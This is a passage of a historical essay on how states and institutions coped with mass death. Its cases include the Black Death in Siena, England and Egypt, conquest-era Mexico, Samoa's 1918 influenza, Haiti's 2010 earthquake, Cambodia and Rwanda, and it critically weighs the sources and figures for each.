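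Trade took longer to recover. The first new apprentice contract dates from 17 December, and sales on credit almost disappear for the rest of the year. Emery attributes this more to broken business ties than to fear. In August, for example, a cloth merchant's heirs tried to recover 21 bales he had given another merchant to deliver to his son in Sicily, after all three men had died.

The courts reopened within eight weeks but were short of qualified people for years. In March 1351 the king extended the terms of three royal judges in the province because there were too few lawyers to replace them. The courts recovered in June 1348 if recovery means holding sittings, but only after March 1351 if it means having enough judges.

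Emery also notes that 32 of the 45 survivors do not appear in any document from the plague weeks, and suggests they may have stayed safe by not working. This is weak evidence, because about three-quarters of the whole group are missing from those documents.

### Did officials abandon their posts?

*Communities and crisis* (Wray, 2009) found that notaries, officials, doctors and clergy in Bologna went on serving the public during the Black Death, and that families stayed together. It used the notaries' records, which include more than a thousand wills, to test chroniclers' descriptions of a complete breakdown of ordinary duty. In Agnolo's account of Siena, for example, fathers abandoned their children, wives left their husbands, and nobody would bury the dead for money or friendship.

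Wills show that notaries and clergy kept working among the sick. Wray explains in *Children during the Black Death* that notaries wrote most wills in the homes of the people making them, the great majority of whom said they were sick. A clergyman had to confirm a sick person's identity, and every will in the city's official register has at least one priest or friar among its witnesses. The clergyman also had to attend the will's public registration, so the registry must have been working too.

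That is strong evidence against a total collapse, but it cannot show how often people were abandoned. A will exists only if a notary came. The rules also required a clergyman at a sick person's will, so the presence of one at every registered will does not show how many people sent for a priest in vain. Emery's evidence from Perpignan has the same limit. Siena's council also recorded some disorder. In September 1348 it gave the podestà special powers to punish undertakers who had robbed the houses of the dead. Agnolo may have described real events and made them sound universal.

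### England could pass a law but not enforce it

Edward III's government in England issued the Ordinance of Labourers on 18 June 1349, while plague was still killing people in the east, the midlands and the north. When Parliament met in February 1351, for the first time since the outbreak, it reinforced the ordinance with the Statute of Labourers. The two laws capped wages at their pre-plague level, favoured yearly contracts over day work, forced able-bodied people without jobs to take them, and stopped workers from leaving home if there was work there. The Crown created a new kind of judge, the justices of labourers, who sat four times a year in every county. *The implementation of national labour legislation in England after the Black Death* (Bailey 2024) calls the laws an unprecedented intrusion into the labour market.

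The laws worked for a few years. Jedwab and colleagues judge them highly effective at holding down money wages in the 1350s. In the first two years, when prices rose sharply, English building workers' real wages fell by about 20 per cent. In Florence, where the authorities let urban wages rise, unskilled workers' real wages rose by 87 per cent in the same period. Bailey credits England's early success partly to keen justices but mainly to a tax break that let communities use the fines to reduce their tax bills. The justices in Colchester raised more than £84 in fines in 1352.

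The government withdrew the tax break in the late 1350s, and the laws lost their force at about the same time. By the early 1370s a carpenter earned 4.3 pence a day, up from 3 pence before the plague.

To find out why the laws failed, Bailey looked at the courts that landlords and towns ran. These employers needed cheap labour and could have prosecuted workers under the statute. Earlier historians had found a few such cases and assumed there were many more, but Bailey also counted the sessions with none. On seven of the eight manors he sampled, the courts brought no public prosecutions under the statute in more than 500 sessions between 1350 and 1400. The court of the eighth, Brandon in Suffolk, punished thirteen people for leaving during the harvest, eleven of them in one case in 1396. Colchester's town court dealt with only five cases in twelve sampled years.

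Royal judges did much more to enforce the legal limits on wages. In Norfolk and Suffolk, surviving records from a few years in the 1360s and 1370s list 468 people accused of taking excessive wages. But the Crown had very few paid officials and depended on unpaid local jurors to report their neighbours. Many lords themselves paid more than the legal rate. Bailey says we cannot know whether local employers disagreed with the law or supported it privately but feared the trouble it would cause.

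The record of enforcement of the labour laws is not evidence that the plague weakened the English state, because the government had never tried to control wages across the country before and there was no earlier level of enforcement to fall from. In other ways the legal system was doing more than before. Bailey sampled one term a year in the Court of Common Pleas, a royal court that heard private lawsuits, and found that suits based on the labour laws rose from 61 in 1355 to 272 in 1365. Employers were willing to sue servants who had left them, or the rivals who had hired those servants, even when they would not prosecute workers for the public good.

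### Whom did governments fail?

Many of Europe's rulers failed to protect their Jewish subjects, whom people blamed for spreading the disease. At least 363 European towns had Jewish communities on the eve of the plague, and Jedwab and colleagues report that mobs or authorities killed or expelled half of these communities. They cite Finley and Koyama's study of 340 communities in the Holy Roman Empire, the patchwork of states that covered much of central Europe. The killing was worse in lands under bishops and archbishops and in self-governing cities than under the emperor or the leading secular princes. Finley and Koyama argue that no single ruler in the more fragmented areas had enough at stake to stop the violence. A government could keep its courts and tax offices open and still fail at the basic job of keeping order.

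Small places also lost people to larger ones. Barcelona regained its former population in about five years and Venice in 25, chiefly through migration, since deaths normally outnumbered births in medieval towns. By 1500 the average city had recovered. But Winchester fell from at least 5,000 inhabitants before the plague to 3,000 in 1377 and never recovered. More than 1,300 English villages disappeared between 1350 and 1500, most of them gradually as people left. The figures can be unreliable even for famous cities; Jedwab and colleagues say in one passage that Florence recovered in 30 years and in another that it took many centuries.

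### Did the plague make states stronger?

Jedwab and colleagues list stronger states among the plague's long-run effects. The reasoning is that a ruler's total revenue fell, but each survivor had more income to spare after buying food, so taxes could take a larger share of income. Rulers could then pay for armies and officials and absorb weaker neighbours. In France, for example, the Crown began regularly collecting the *taille*, a direct tax on peasants, only after the Black Death.

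Europe had at least 154 sovereign states in 1300, 127 in 1500 and 75 in 1800. In their survey, Jedwab and colleagues divided Western Europe into squares 400 kilometres across and compared each square's death rate with the change in its number of states. Every additional 10 per cent of mortality was associated with about 2.5 fewer states by 1700.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The link is much weaker for 1500 than for 1700, so most of the supposed effect appeared more than 150 years after the plague, when much else had changed. The comparison adjusts only for each square's land area and its number of states in 1300, and it fills in death rates for much of the map from the nearest places with data. War is an obvious rival explanation, since France needed the *taille* for its long war with England, which had begun before the plague. A fall in the number of states also means that some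 governments ceased to exist, even if the ones that took them over may have been stronger.

Higher taxes also helped provoke major peasant revolts in northern France in 1358 and in England in 1381.

Bailey's evidence for a stronger state is narrower and more convincing, because he traces particular institutions over time. By 1368 the justices of labourers had merged with the justices of the peace, who met quarterly in each English county until the early 1970s. From 1388 Parliament rewrote the labour laws to deal with vagrants and the idle, and these laws eventually led to England's poor laws. The government failed to hold wages down, but it established that it could intervene in the labour market.

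### Whose records survived?

Historians have studied Siena and Perpignan closely because so many of their documents survive. Governments that broke down likely left fewer records, so studying the best-documented cities probably makes fourteenth-century governments look sturdier than they were.

Even in Siena, the records can give a distorted picture. Only one Sienese notary's register survives that begins before the plague and continues after it, and its owner, Ser Francesco di Pietro, probably fled the city. He wrote an entry there on 31 March 1348 and then left several pages blank. His next entry is from the seaport of Talamone in September, and he did not work in Siena again until January.

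Counting the court sessions where nothing relevant happened, as Bailey does, is a good way to avoid relying on striking cases, but it works only for courts that left records. For the worst-hit places, the best hope is that a larger government nearby kept records. In April 1353 Siena's council merged the village of Cofreno with a neighbour because it had only four men left. If the council had stopped meeting too, there might be no record of what happened to Cofreno.

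## Why did mass death do lasting damage in Egypt, the Americas and Samoa?

Plague reached Alexandria in 1347, a year before it struck Siena. Siena's budget nearly balanced again within five years, but by one estimate, Egypt's farms produced less than half of their pre-plague output by 1517. Mass death also did lasting damage in central Mexico, where Indigenous people lost their independence and most of their population, and in Western Samoa, where influenza ruined trust in a colonial government. In each place the deaths were only part of the cause, and historians disagree about how large a part.

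### Egypt's irrigation needed rebuilding every year

Egyptian farming depended on the Nile's yearly flood. The river rose about seven metres, and canals carried the water into enormous basins, where dikes held it for about 45 days while it soaked the soil and left fertile silt. Farmers then let the water run back to the river and sowed the winter crop. Silt also built up in the canals, often by half a metre or more in a year, and people cut gaps in the dikes to let water through, so labourers had to dredge the canals and rebuild the dikes every spring.

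*Plague Depopulation and Irrigation Decay in Medieval Egypt* (Borsch 2014) argues that plague deaths broke this cycle of irrigation repair. Three fifteenth-century writers reported that 120,000 men a year worked on the larger canals and dikes, which linked villages to one another and to the river. Borsch finds this believable because nineteenth-century engineers reported between 91,000 and 165,000 men doing similar work for 100 days or more. Villages needed still more labour for their own smaller works.

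The plague killed workers but left the same length of dikes to maintain. Suppose Egypt had three million country people, a quarter of them men of working age. The larger works would have needed 16 per cent of these men. If 40 per cent of the population died, the same works would have needed 27 per cent of the surviving men. That burden would have been much heavier but not impossible, so a shortage of workers probably can't explain the decay by itself.

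Egypt's rulers, the Mamluks, made the shortage worse. They were a caste of soldiers who had been brought to Egypt as slaves and had taken over the government. They had little reason to invest in their estates because they could not pass them on to heirs, according to Samuel Cohn's review of Borsch's 2005 book, *The Black Death in Egypt and England*. After the plague they raised rents, forced peasants to work without wages and kept taxes meant for irrigation. In England, by contrast, landlords failed to resist workers' demands, as Borsch notes in *Thirty Years after Lopez, Miskimin, and Udovitch* (2004), and income per head rose.

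The best evidence that the irrigation system was failing comes from flood levels. Officials measured the Nile in cubits of about 46 centimetres. A flood of 17 or 18 cubits was ideal, and one of 19 or 20 could drown fields and villages. But the encyclopedist al-Qalqashandi wrote in the early fifteenth century that even floods of 19 or 20 cubits no longer watered the land properly. Blocked canals and leaking dikes explain the change better than silt, which raised the fields far too slowly, by only about a millimetre a year. In 1432 the flood ruined crops in some villages while leaving land elsewhere dry.

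When a large dike gave way, the water could also break the dikes of the next basin, and a chain could include up to eight basins. Borsch describes decades of slow neglect with sudden regional collapses, each of which made repair more expensive.

### How much poorer did Egypt become?

Borsch estimates that farm output had fallen to 50 per cent of its 1315 level by 1400 and to 42 per cent by 1517. He also cites the historian Imad Abu Ghazi, who suggests that rural Egypt lost more than 40 per cent of its people between 1347 and 1517. Output per head would have fallen by 30 per cent by 1517 if 40 per cent of people died or left, but by only 16 per cent if half did.

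The output figures are shaky. Borsch extrapolated the figure for 1400 from treasury accounts, which record what the government collected rather than what farmers grew, and the regime was selling land to raise cash. Most of the estimated fall also came before 1400, although many of the disasters chroniclers describe came later. A land survey of 1528 provides firmer evidence. In al-Buhayra province, villages at the far ends of the main canals produced little or nothing, as they would if the canals were failing.

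The death toll in the countryside is also uncertain. Borsch estimated deaths in provincial towns by scaling the rise and fall of daily deaths in Cairo to the few figures that survive for those towns. This gave 4,652 deaths for Minuf in 1407, close to the 4,400 a chronicler reported. But these towns probably had 20,000 to 40,000 people, so they may be a poor guide to small villages.

Pamuk and Shatzmiller (2014) are less pessimistic. In *Plagues, Wages, and Economic Change in the Islamic Middle East, 700–1500*, they estimate that income per head in northern Egypt was about the same in 1430 as in 1220, but 1220 was a low point. Their data on prices and unskilled workers' wages in Cairo allow a comparison with the years just before the plague.

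| Year | Monthly wage in gold dinars | Wheat it could buy |
|---|---|---|
| 1310 | 2.0 | 175 kg |
| 1385 | 2.7 | 223 kg |
| 1430 | 2.6 | 140 kg |
| 1480 | 2.6 | 166 kg |

Workers gained at first, as they did in much of Europe, but by 1430 their wages bought less wheat than before the plague. Measured against a basket that also includes beans, meat, oil and cloth, wages were about 11 per cent below their 1310 level in 1430 and had returned to it by 1480. These figures and Borsch's both show that the survivors' gains did not last, and differ mainly on how far living standards fell. Pamuk and Shatzmiller had only about a dozen wage observations for the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, all from towns, so their figures can't show how peasants fared.

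The Mamluks faced other problems besides plague. *Modelling Climate and Societal Resilience in the Eastern Mediterranean* describes civil wars, lost territory and a drier climate in the decades after 1346, though its climate evidence comes mainly from outside Egypt. According to Cohn's review, irrigation had expanded greatly under the same landholding system before the plague, when the population was growing, so bad incentives alone don't explain the decay either. The landholding system seems to have worked only while labour was plentiful.

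### Which governments survived in central Mexico?

Nobody counted the people of the Americas in 1492. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber proposed 8.4 million in 1939, and Henry Dobyns proposed at least 90 million in 1966. For central Mexico alone, Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah estimated about 25 million in 1519, largely by inferring the number of households from records of tribute paid to the Aztec empire. Ángel Rosenblat put the whole of Mexico at about 4.5 million. A fall to one million, roughly Cook and Borah's figure for 1605, would be a loss of 96 per cent from 25 million, or 78 per cent from 4.5 million.

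Smallpox arrived in 1520, in the middle of a war. It killed Cuitláhuac, who had ruled the Aztec capital Tenochtitlan for less than three months. It also killed Maxixcatzin, a ruler of Tlaxcala, which had allied with the Spaniards. Successors replaced both men, and both sides kept fighting. The Spaniards and their far more numerous Indigenous allies took Tenochtitlan in August 1521.

Two more great epidemics began in 1545 and 1576. Nahuatl speakers called them *cocoliztli*, or pestilence, and historians still aren't certain what disease they were. In 2018 Åshild Vågene and colleagues reported finding DNA from *Salmonella enterica*, a bacterium that can cause enteric fever, in people buried at Teposcolula-Yucundaa in southern Mexico during the 1545 epidemic. Their method could not rule out some other infections, including many viruses.

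The Aztec empire disappeared, but many of the local states under it survived. James Lockhart's *The Nahuas After the Conquest* (1992) shows that the *altepetl*, a small state with its own territory and ruling families, became the basis for Spanish tax districts, parishes and town councils. Tlaxcala's council kept minutes in Nahuatl from the 1540s, during the period of the great epidemics. Other communities shrank until officials merged them or moved the remaining people. The councils that survived lost much of their authority over land and labour.

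The Spaniards first collected tribute and labour through local rulers. Under a system called *encomienda*, the Crown assigned these rulers' subjects to individual colonists. In 1549 it ordered an end to the labour part of these grants. Officials came to rely instead on the *repartimiento*, a rotating draft that required each town to send a share of its men for paid but compulsory work. They also moved towards charging tribute per household. If they did not recount a town after an epidemic, the survivors had to pay the dead's share, so towns petitioned for new counts. The state had considerable capacity, since it kept collecting tribute and drafting labour through the losses, but much of that capacity served the conquerors.

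In central Mexico, the effects of the deaths can't be separated from those of conquest. Disease weakened resistance to the Spanish, while war, hunger and forced labour probably made disease deadlier. On the Caribbean island of Hispaniola, a Spanish count in 1514 found only about 26,000 Indigenous people, four years before the island's first recorded smallpox epidemic. Earlier diseases may have gone unrecorded, but forced labour and violence had already done enormous damage.

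### Two Samoas in 1918

The steamer *Talune* brought influenza from Auckland to Western Samoa on 7 November 1918. New Zealand had run the islands under military occupation since seizing them from Germany in 1914. By the end of 1918, 7,542 people had died, about a fifth of the population, according to the Samoan Epidemic Commission (1919), New Zealand's official inquiry. The commissioners thought later deaths might bring the total to 8,500, or 22 per cent. The disease killed about 30 per cent of men, 22 per cent of women and 11 per cent of children.

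Poor administration helped cause these deaths. Auckland's port papers did not mention the influenza in the city, and the captain did not tell the health officer at Apia, Western Samoa's main port, that Fiji had quarantined the ship. The officer had no experience of port work, and neither he nor his superior knew of any local port rules. One department used rules from the 1890s that listed influenza as a dangerous disease, while another followed German rules that did not.

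American Samoa, the smaller group of islands to the east, had no deaths from the epidemic. Its health officer quarantined a ship from San Francisco on 3 November after finding two passengers with pneumonia, although Washington had sent no warning. The US Navy, which governed the islands, tightened the rules when it learned of the outbreak in Western Samoa. The comparison is good evidence that quarantine could save lives, but weaker evidence about how the deaths affected government, because the two administrations already differed in how well they ran their ports.

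In Western Samoa nearly everyone fell ill at once. At one girls' school, only one of 104 pupils escaped the disease. Soldiers and European civilians had to do most of the nursing, feeding and burying, though many of them were also sick. Women who were walking miles each day to deliver food tried to gather patients in a market hall, but the chief medical officer sent the patients home the next day. Villagers later complained that the army had distributed food unevenly. The military governor, Colonel Robert Logan, visited villages and buried some of the dead himself, but he never asked for help from the American naval doctors, who were ten hours away by ship, and on 28 November he cut off radio contact with them.

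The epidemic killed many leaders. The historian John Ryan McLane writes that Western Samoa lost its chiefly and religious elites and half of its most productive age group, and "collapsed". The figure of one half looks too high. On the official count about a quarter of adults died, so half of that age group could have died only if few older people did. But NZHistory, a New Zealand government website, says that many older chiefs died. Leaders more familiar with European ways replaced them.

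Government by chiefs survived because Samoan families could choose new holders for their titles. When the commissioners toured the islands in mid-1919, chiefs received them everywhere, and elected Samoan representatives gave evidence in many districts. The population took longer to recover. At its 1911 to 1917 growth rate, it would have needed about 15 years to regain its former size.

The epidemic did lasting damage to Samoans' trust in New Zealand. The Dominion's newspaper report *Samoa and Epidemic* (January 1919) said that Samoans believed the British had brought the disease to destroy them, and that chiefs had made Logan promise to keep the *Talune* away from the shore if it returned. The report's numbers are unreliable, since it gave over 5,000 deaths for the island of Savai'i, where the official count was 2,716. But the commissioners also found serious failings, and Logan's successor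 faced continuing resentment. Logan predicted that Samoans would get over it "like children". In the late 1920s many of them joined the Mau, a movement for self-rule, though the epidemic was only one source of their anger, alongside newer grievances such as the government's banishment of chiefs. New Zealand formally apologised in 2002.

### Did the same factors cause the damage in each case?

Three explanations recur in these histories: the society depended on constant collective work, it suffered repeated shocks, and rulers or rivals took advantage of the losses. Useful comparisons are England after the Black Death and Egypt during an earlier plague, which began in 541 and kept returning until the eighth century.

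| Case | Large works needing yearly repair | Repeated epidemics | Rulers or rivals who took advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt after 1347 | Yes | Yes | Landholders raised rents and took irrigation taxes |
| Central Mexico after 1520 | In some areas | Yes | Spaniards and their allies conquered the Aztec empire |
| Western Samoa in 1918 | No | No | Little sign of it, but officials failed badly |
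| England after 1348 | Few | Yes | Landlords tried, with limited success |
| Egypt after 541 | Yes | Yes | Persian and then Arab armies conquered it |

The need for constant upkeep explains much of the lasting damage in Egypt but little of it in the Americas or Samoa. The Aztec capital relied on dikes to control the surrounding lakes, and the Spaniards drafted Indigenous labour to build a new dike after a flood in 1555. But much of central Mexico's maize grew without irrigation. In Western Samoa, the urgent work was cooking, nursing and burial. It stopped mainly because people were ill, so most of it could resume when they recovered.

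Repeated epidemics explain slow population recovery better than they explain failing institutions. Egypt had about 28 outbreaks between 1349 and 1517, about one every six years. A population growing by 1 per cent a year gains about 6 per cent in six years, so if the average outbreak killed more than that, the population would have kept shrinking. The link to failing institutions is weaker, because plague also kept returning to England, where wages rose.

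Exploitation fits Egypt and Mexico well, but rulers are easier to blame once the outcome is known. Exploitation also doesn't describe Western Samoa, where officials were negligent and gained nothing from the deaths.

Egypt's earlier plague is a harder test, because all three factors were present. Pamuk and Shatzmiller nevertheless find that Egyptian workers' wages were high in the eighth and ninth centuries, and they estimate that income per head in northern Egypt was about a third higher in 760 than in 1430. Their wage data for Egypt begin only in the early eighth century, so irrigation may have failed and recovered before then. Wheat was also cheap partly because Constantinople had fewer people to feed. Even so, after two centuries of plague and foreign conquest, the surviving labourers in a society that depended on the Nile were better off than those of the fifteenth century.

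## What happens when officials and professionals die in greater numbers than others?

The plagues in Siena and Egypt killed officials along with the people they governed. Three more recent disasters are well-known examples of officials and professionals dying at higher rates than others: the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, the Khmer Rouge's rule of Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, and the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. The most quoted figures for all three tend to mix people who died with people who left. The difference matters because exiles can come back, and some did.

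### How many of Haiti's civil servants died?

The 2010 Haiti earthquake struck near Port-au-Prince at 4:53 p.m. on a Tuesday, when some officials were still in their offices. About 75 per cent of the country's civil servants worked in the capital area, according to the Government of Haiti's *Haiti Earthquake PDNA* (2010), the official assessment of damage and needs. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2011* (2011) reports that the earthquake damaged or destroyed 28 of 29 ministry buildings.

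Published estimates of the share of civil servants who died vary widely, and none comes with a method. The lowest is nearly 17 per cent, from a news story that doesn't give the origin of the count. It is quoted in *Haiti fact of the day*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Human Rights Watch gives a range of 20 to 40 per cent, taken from charities, news outlets and the World Bank, but that is for civil servants the government "lost", which could include people who left. *Governance and Rule of Law*, a fact sheet from the American aid agency USAID, puts the deaths at up to 30 per cent of the civil service. *Analysis of the International and US Response to the Haiti Earthquake* (Kirsch, Sauer and Guha Sapir, 2012) puts them at almost a third of 60,000 civil servants and cites no source.

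The "one third" most likely comes from a count of everyone missing from work. *Haiti*, a December 2010 review by the UN Development Programme, reports that more than 16,000 civil servants had died and many others had left the country. Many of those who left had since returned, but the workforce was still down by 33 per cent. The deaths alone come to 27 per cent of a workforce of 60,000. Later writers may have reported the missing third as dead, though the documents don't prove it.

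The size of the workforce is also uncertain. HaitiLibre's *The Haitian Public Service in figures* reports that a later census of civil servants found more than 12,000 people, most of them in education, who were working but were not on the finance ministry's registers. In 2016–17 the civil service had about 82,000 people including contract staff and about 57,000 without them, according to HaitiLibre's *The Haitian civil service in figures*. Sixteen thousand deaths would be 20 per cent of the larger number and 28 per cent of the smaller, so the published shares could differ partly because sources define "civil servant" differently.

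### Could a third of them have died?

The claim can be checked against the total number of deaths, which is disputed. The government estimated 222,570, but nobody has documented how it arrived at that figure. Doocy, Cherewick and Kirsch (2013), in *Mortality following the Haitian earthquake of 2010*, surveyed about 1,200 affected households in Port-au-Prince a year after the earthquake. They found 24 deaths per thousand people, which implies a total of 49,033 to 86,555. Schwartz, Pierre and Calpas (2011), in *BARR Survey Report*, estimated 46,190 to 84,961. The table shows what share of all the dead would have been civil servants, assuming a civil service of 60,000.

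| Claim about civil servants | Deaths | If 46,190 people died | If 84,961 died | If 222,570 died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 per cent died | 10,200 | 22% | 12% | 5% |
| UNDP's count | 16,000 | 35% | 19% | 7% |
| One third died | 20,000 | 43% | 24% | 9% |
| 40 per cent died | 24,000 | 52% | 28% | 11% |

If three-quarters of the civil service worked in the capital area, about 45,000 civil servants were there, making up less than 2 per cent of its population. At the death rate Doocy and colleagues found among residents in general, about 1,100 of them would have died. For 20,000 to have died there, the earthquake would have had to kill 44 per cent of them, about 18 times that rate.

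Civil servants probably faced more danger than other people. Doocy and colleagues found that residents of multi-storey buildings died at nearly twice the rate of those in single-storey ones, and many government offices had several floors. But an eighteenfold difference should also appear in other figures, and it doesn't. Households in which someone had higher education lost 24 people per thousand, the same as the average, though this estimate is imprecise and many civil servants had not been to university. In a police force of very roughly 10,000, 75 officers were killed and 70 were missing. Two of the 30 senators died, as did at least ten members of the judiciary.

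The government's budget doesn't fit the loss of a third of its staff either. In July 2010, the World Bank's *Program Document for a Proposed Grant* (2010) forecast a wage bill of 5.5 per cent of GDP, up from 5.0 per cent the year before. After allowing for the smaller economy, this was a rise of about 9 per cent in cash, roughly in line with expected inflation. Compensation or new hiring could have hidden some losses, but probably not such large ones.

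The surveys may have undercounted the dead, because nobody could interview households in which everyone had died. A critic in HuffPost also objected to the Schwartz estimate's false precision and to its conclusions about camps the researchers had not visited. The one-third claim is less absurd if the official toll is right, but it would still mean that civil servants, who were about 0.6 per cent of Haitians, made up 9 per cent of the dead. The claim is probably false, and UNDP's figure of 16,000 is hard to accept too. Haiti is therefore poor evidence for what happens to a state that loses a third of its officials, although people often cite it for this purpose.

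### What crippled the Haitian state?

Deaths did matter in particular offices. Haiti's tax office lost its top four directors, and its chief engineer said in the Los Angeles Times' *Workers struggle to save Haiti history buried in rubble of tax office* that losing them would be harder to overcome than losing the papers. The finance minister said most government databases seemed to have survived or to have backups elsewhere.

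The loss of buildings and records also weakened the state. The earthquake destroyed much of the justice system's archives and hit 49 of its buildings. All of the main prison's more than 5,400 inmates escaped, and eight months later the authorities had recaptured 629. The Supreme Court was still not functioning in September. Tax revenue for the year was expected to reach only 80 per cent of the earlier forecast. The World Bank attributed the shortfall to lost staff, destroyed tax offices and a collapse in trade, all in the city where the state collected more than 85 per cent of its revenue.

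Yet some functions came back fairly soon. The World Bank's *Rebuilding Haitian Infrastructure and Institutions* (2019) reports that the finance ministry, with foreign help, could process its own payroll again by early 2011, and that it had restored budgeting and tax collection by 2012. The Bank was assessing its own project, and it says the public finance bodies were not all back to normal until 2017. The civil protection department also suffered heavy losses, but it opened an emergency centre in the capital and ten more around the country when Hurricane Tomas arrived in November 2010.

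The Haitian state had been weak long before the 2010 earthquake. *Haiti's Failed Quest for Stability and Development after the 2010 Earthquake* (Echebarria, 2023) recounts that François Duvalier, the dictator from 1957 to 1971, abolished senior civil service posts to make room for unskilled jobs he could give to supporters, and that many doctors, teachers and engineers emigrated. Just before the earthquake, over 70 per cent of Haitians had no access to administrative services.

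Donors then mostly bypassed the government. It received about $22 million, or 0.9 per cent of the $2.4 billion in humanitarian aid that donors provided from 2010 to 2012, according to *Haiti by the Numbers, Ten Years Later* (2020) from CEPR, a Washington think tank. *A decade after the earthquake, Haiti still struggles to recover* (Savard, Sael and Clormeus, 2020) reports that an estimated 2,000 private aid organisations responded, but the planning ministry, which was supposed to supervise them, had barely 300 on its list. Some coordination meetings were in English, so local officials could not take part.

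The 0.9 per cent excludes money that donors paid directly into the government's budget. The World Bank expected this budget support to reach 3.9 per cent of GDP in 2010, when the government's own revenue was about 10 per cent of GDP. The Bank also took over the payroll for a time to encourage staff to return to work. Aid seems to have helped where it went through the ministries.

Donors avoided the government because they thought it slow and corrupt, and they had some reason to. Venezuela's Petrocaribe programme, which supplied oil on easy credit, gave the Haitian government an average of $271 million a year from 2011 to 2015. By 2018 there were huge protests over what had happened to the money. More money for the ministries might not have rebuilt them. But Echebarria argues that bypassing them weakened them further, and it gave officials less practice at running things.

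The timing suggests that deaths explain little of the long-run failure. The finance ministry resumed its main work within two years. But five years after the earthquake the government had still not rebuilt most public buildings, and public order began to collapse in 2018. By then the government could have replaced most of the dead, if it had been able to recruit and train people. The state's earlier weakness, the politics of the 2010s and the donors' habits are better explanations, though no one has measured their separate effects.

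### Who was left in Cambodia?

The evidence for selective killing is much stronger in Cambodia. The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement led by Pol Pot, took power in April 1975. They emptied the cities, abolished money and closed the courts and most schools. They executed officials and officers of the old government, along with many educated people. Others died of hunger, disease and overwork. The historian Ben Kiernan estimated in *The Pol Pot Regime* (1996) that 1.67 million of 7.9 million people died, or 21 per cent. He put the rate at 29 per cent for the "new people", mostly city-dwellers whom the regime distrusted, and 16 per cent for the rural "base people". Later demographic work by Patrick Heuveline gives a range of 1.2 to 2.8 million deaths.

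Counts of surviving professionals suggest much heavier losses. By one commonly repeated count, fewer than 50 of 450 to 500 doctors were left in 1979. Estimates for teachers put the loss at 75 to 80 per cent, and Dolores Donovan's *Cambodia: Building a Legal System from Scratch* (1993) put the number of remaining legal professionals at between six and ten. Many such figures originated with the government that Vietnam installed after driving out the Khmer Rouge in January 1979. That government had good reason to publicise Khmer Rouge crimes, and it could count only the survivors it could find.

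If doctors had died at the rate Kiernan gives for city Khmer, 25 per cent, about 340 of 450 would have lived. Deliberate killing and flight each explain some of the gap between 340 and 50. Doctors and lawyers had the money and contacts to leave before April 1975, and some who stayed survived by hiding their education. After 1979, hundreds of thousands of people left for the Thai border, including professionals who had lived through the whole regime. The historian Michael Vickery argued in *Cambodia 1975–1982* (1984) that more educated people had survived than the new government claimed. Whether doctors had died or left hardly mattered to patients in 1980, but it means that the fall from 450 to 50 gives only an upper limit on how many the regime killed.

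Damien de Walque's *The Socio-Demographic Legacy of the Khmer Rouge Period in Cambodia* (2006) used a national household survey from 2000 and found that people from urban or educated backgrounds were more likely to have died. Men died more often than women, which suggests that violence as well as hunger caused the deaths.

The new government reopened schools in September 1979, and nearly a million children enrolled in the first school year. It recruited almost anyone who could read as a teacher and gave them a few weeks or months of training. A slogan of the time was that those who knew more should teach those who knew less, and those who knew less should teach those who knew nothing. The medical school also reopened within about a year, with Vietnamese lecturers and shortened courses.

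Courts took far longer to rebuild. The government held a show trial of Pol Pot in his absence in August 1979, but it set up ordinary courts only gradually during the 1980s. Many of the people who staffed them were former teachers, and their legal training consisted of short courses. A full law faculty returned in the early 1990s, and a dedicated school for judges opened only in the early 2000s. Progress was slow partly because lawyers were scarce and partly because the ruling party wanted courts it could direct, which would have been harder with trained, independent judges.

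De Walque found that people who were of school age under the Khmer Rouge, especially men, got less education than those born earlier or later. *The Long-Term Effects of Civil Conflicts on Education, Earnings, and Fertility* (Islam et al., 2016) found that people whose primary schooling was interrupted by Cambodia's conflicts were also earning less decades later. Neither result isolates the effect of losing teachers, because the regime had shut the schools anyway.

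Donald Grasse's *State Terror and Long-Run Development* (2024) comes closer to measuring the effect of repression itself. Grasse compared villages on either side of a border between two Khmer Rouge zones, one of which had much more brutal leaders. Villages on the more brutal side are poorer today, and their people had less education soon after the regime fell. Since both sides lived under the Khmer Rouge, the comparison probably understates the total damage. It also can't show how much worse the courts or hospitals became, because it measures the wealth of villages.

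### Rwanda's courts and their prisoners

The Rwandan genocide left the courts with far fewer staff and an enormous amount of work. Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists organised the killing of at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority, in a country of more than seven million. They killed the president of the constitutional court on the first morning. According to government figures, the number of judges fell from 758 before the genocide to 244 after it, and the number of prosecutors fell from 70 to 12. The missing judges included some who had fled abroad and others who were suspects, as well as those who had been killed. Estimates of the number of practising lawyers left range from about ten to fifty.

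Even before the 1994 genocide, most Rwandan judges had no law degree, so they were easier to replace. Foreign organisations helped run crash courses of a few months for new judges. By 2003 Rwanda had about 700 judges again, but only 74 of them had law degrees. A reform in 2004 cut this to about 220, nearly all of them qualified. The number of judges is therefore a poor measure of the judiciary's recovery, because it fell sharply while the judiciary was becoming more professional.

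Prisoners were the more urgent problem. The new government, led by the Tutsi-dominated rebel army that had ended the genocide, arrested suspects much faster than it could try them. By 1998 about 130,000 people were in prisons with room for some 12,000, and the courts had tried 1,292 genocide suspects since the first trials in December 1996. At that pace, clearing the backlog would have taken about 200 years. Even with three times as many judges, most prisoners would have died before trial. A UN tribunal in Tanzania prosecuted leading figures, but it indicted only 93 people in total and cost well over a billion dollars.

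The government turned to *gacaca*, an old form of village hearing for disputes such as those over land and livestock. Communities elected about 250,000 lay judges in 2001, a number later reduced to about 170,000, and trials spread across the country in 2006. The trials had no prosecutors or defence lawyers, and residents gave evidence in public. Suspects who confessed could get shorter sentences, served partly as community service. By the time the courts closed in 2012, about 12,000 had dealt with nearly two million cases involving around a million people. About two-thirds of the cases concerned property.

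The government spent roughly $50 million on gacaca, or about $25 a case. That figure excludes most of the labour. If 170,000 unpaid judges sat one day a week for a year, they gave up over eight million days of work, and their neighbours had to attend too. Witnesses also suffered psychologically. Karen Brounéus surveyed 1,200 Rwandans for *The Trauma of Truth Telling* (2010) and found more depression and post-traumatic stress among those who had testified at gacaca than among those who had not.

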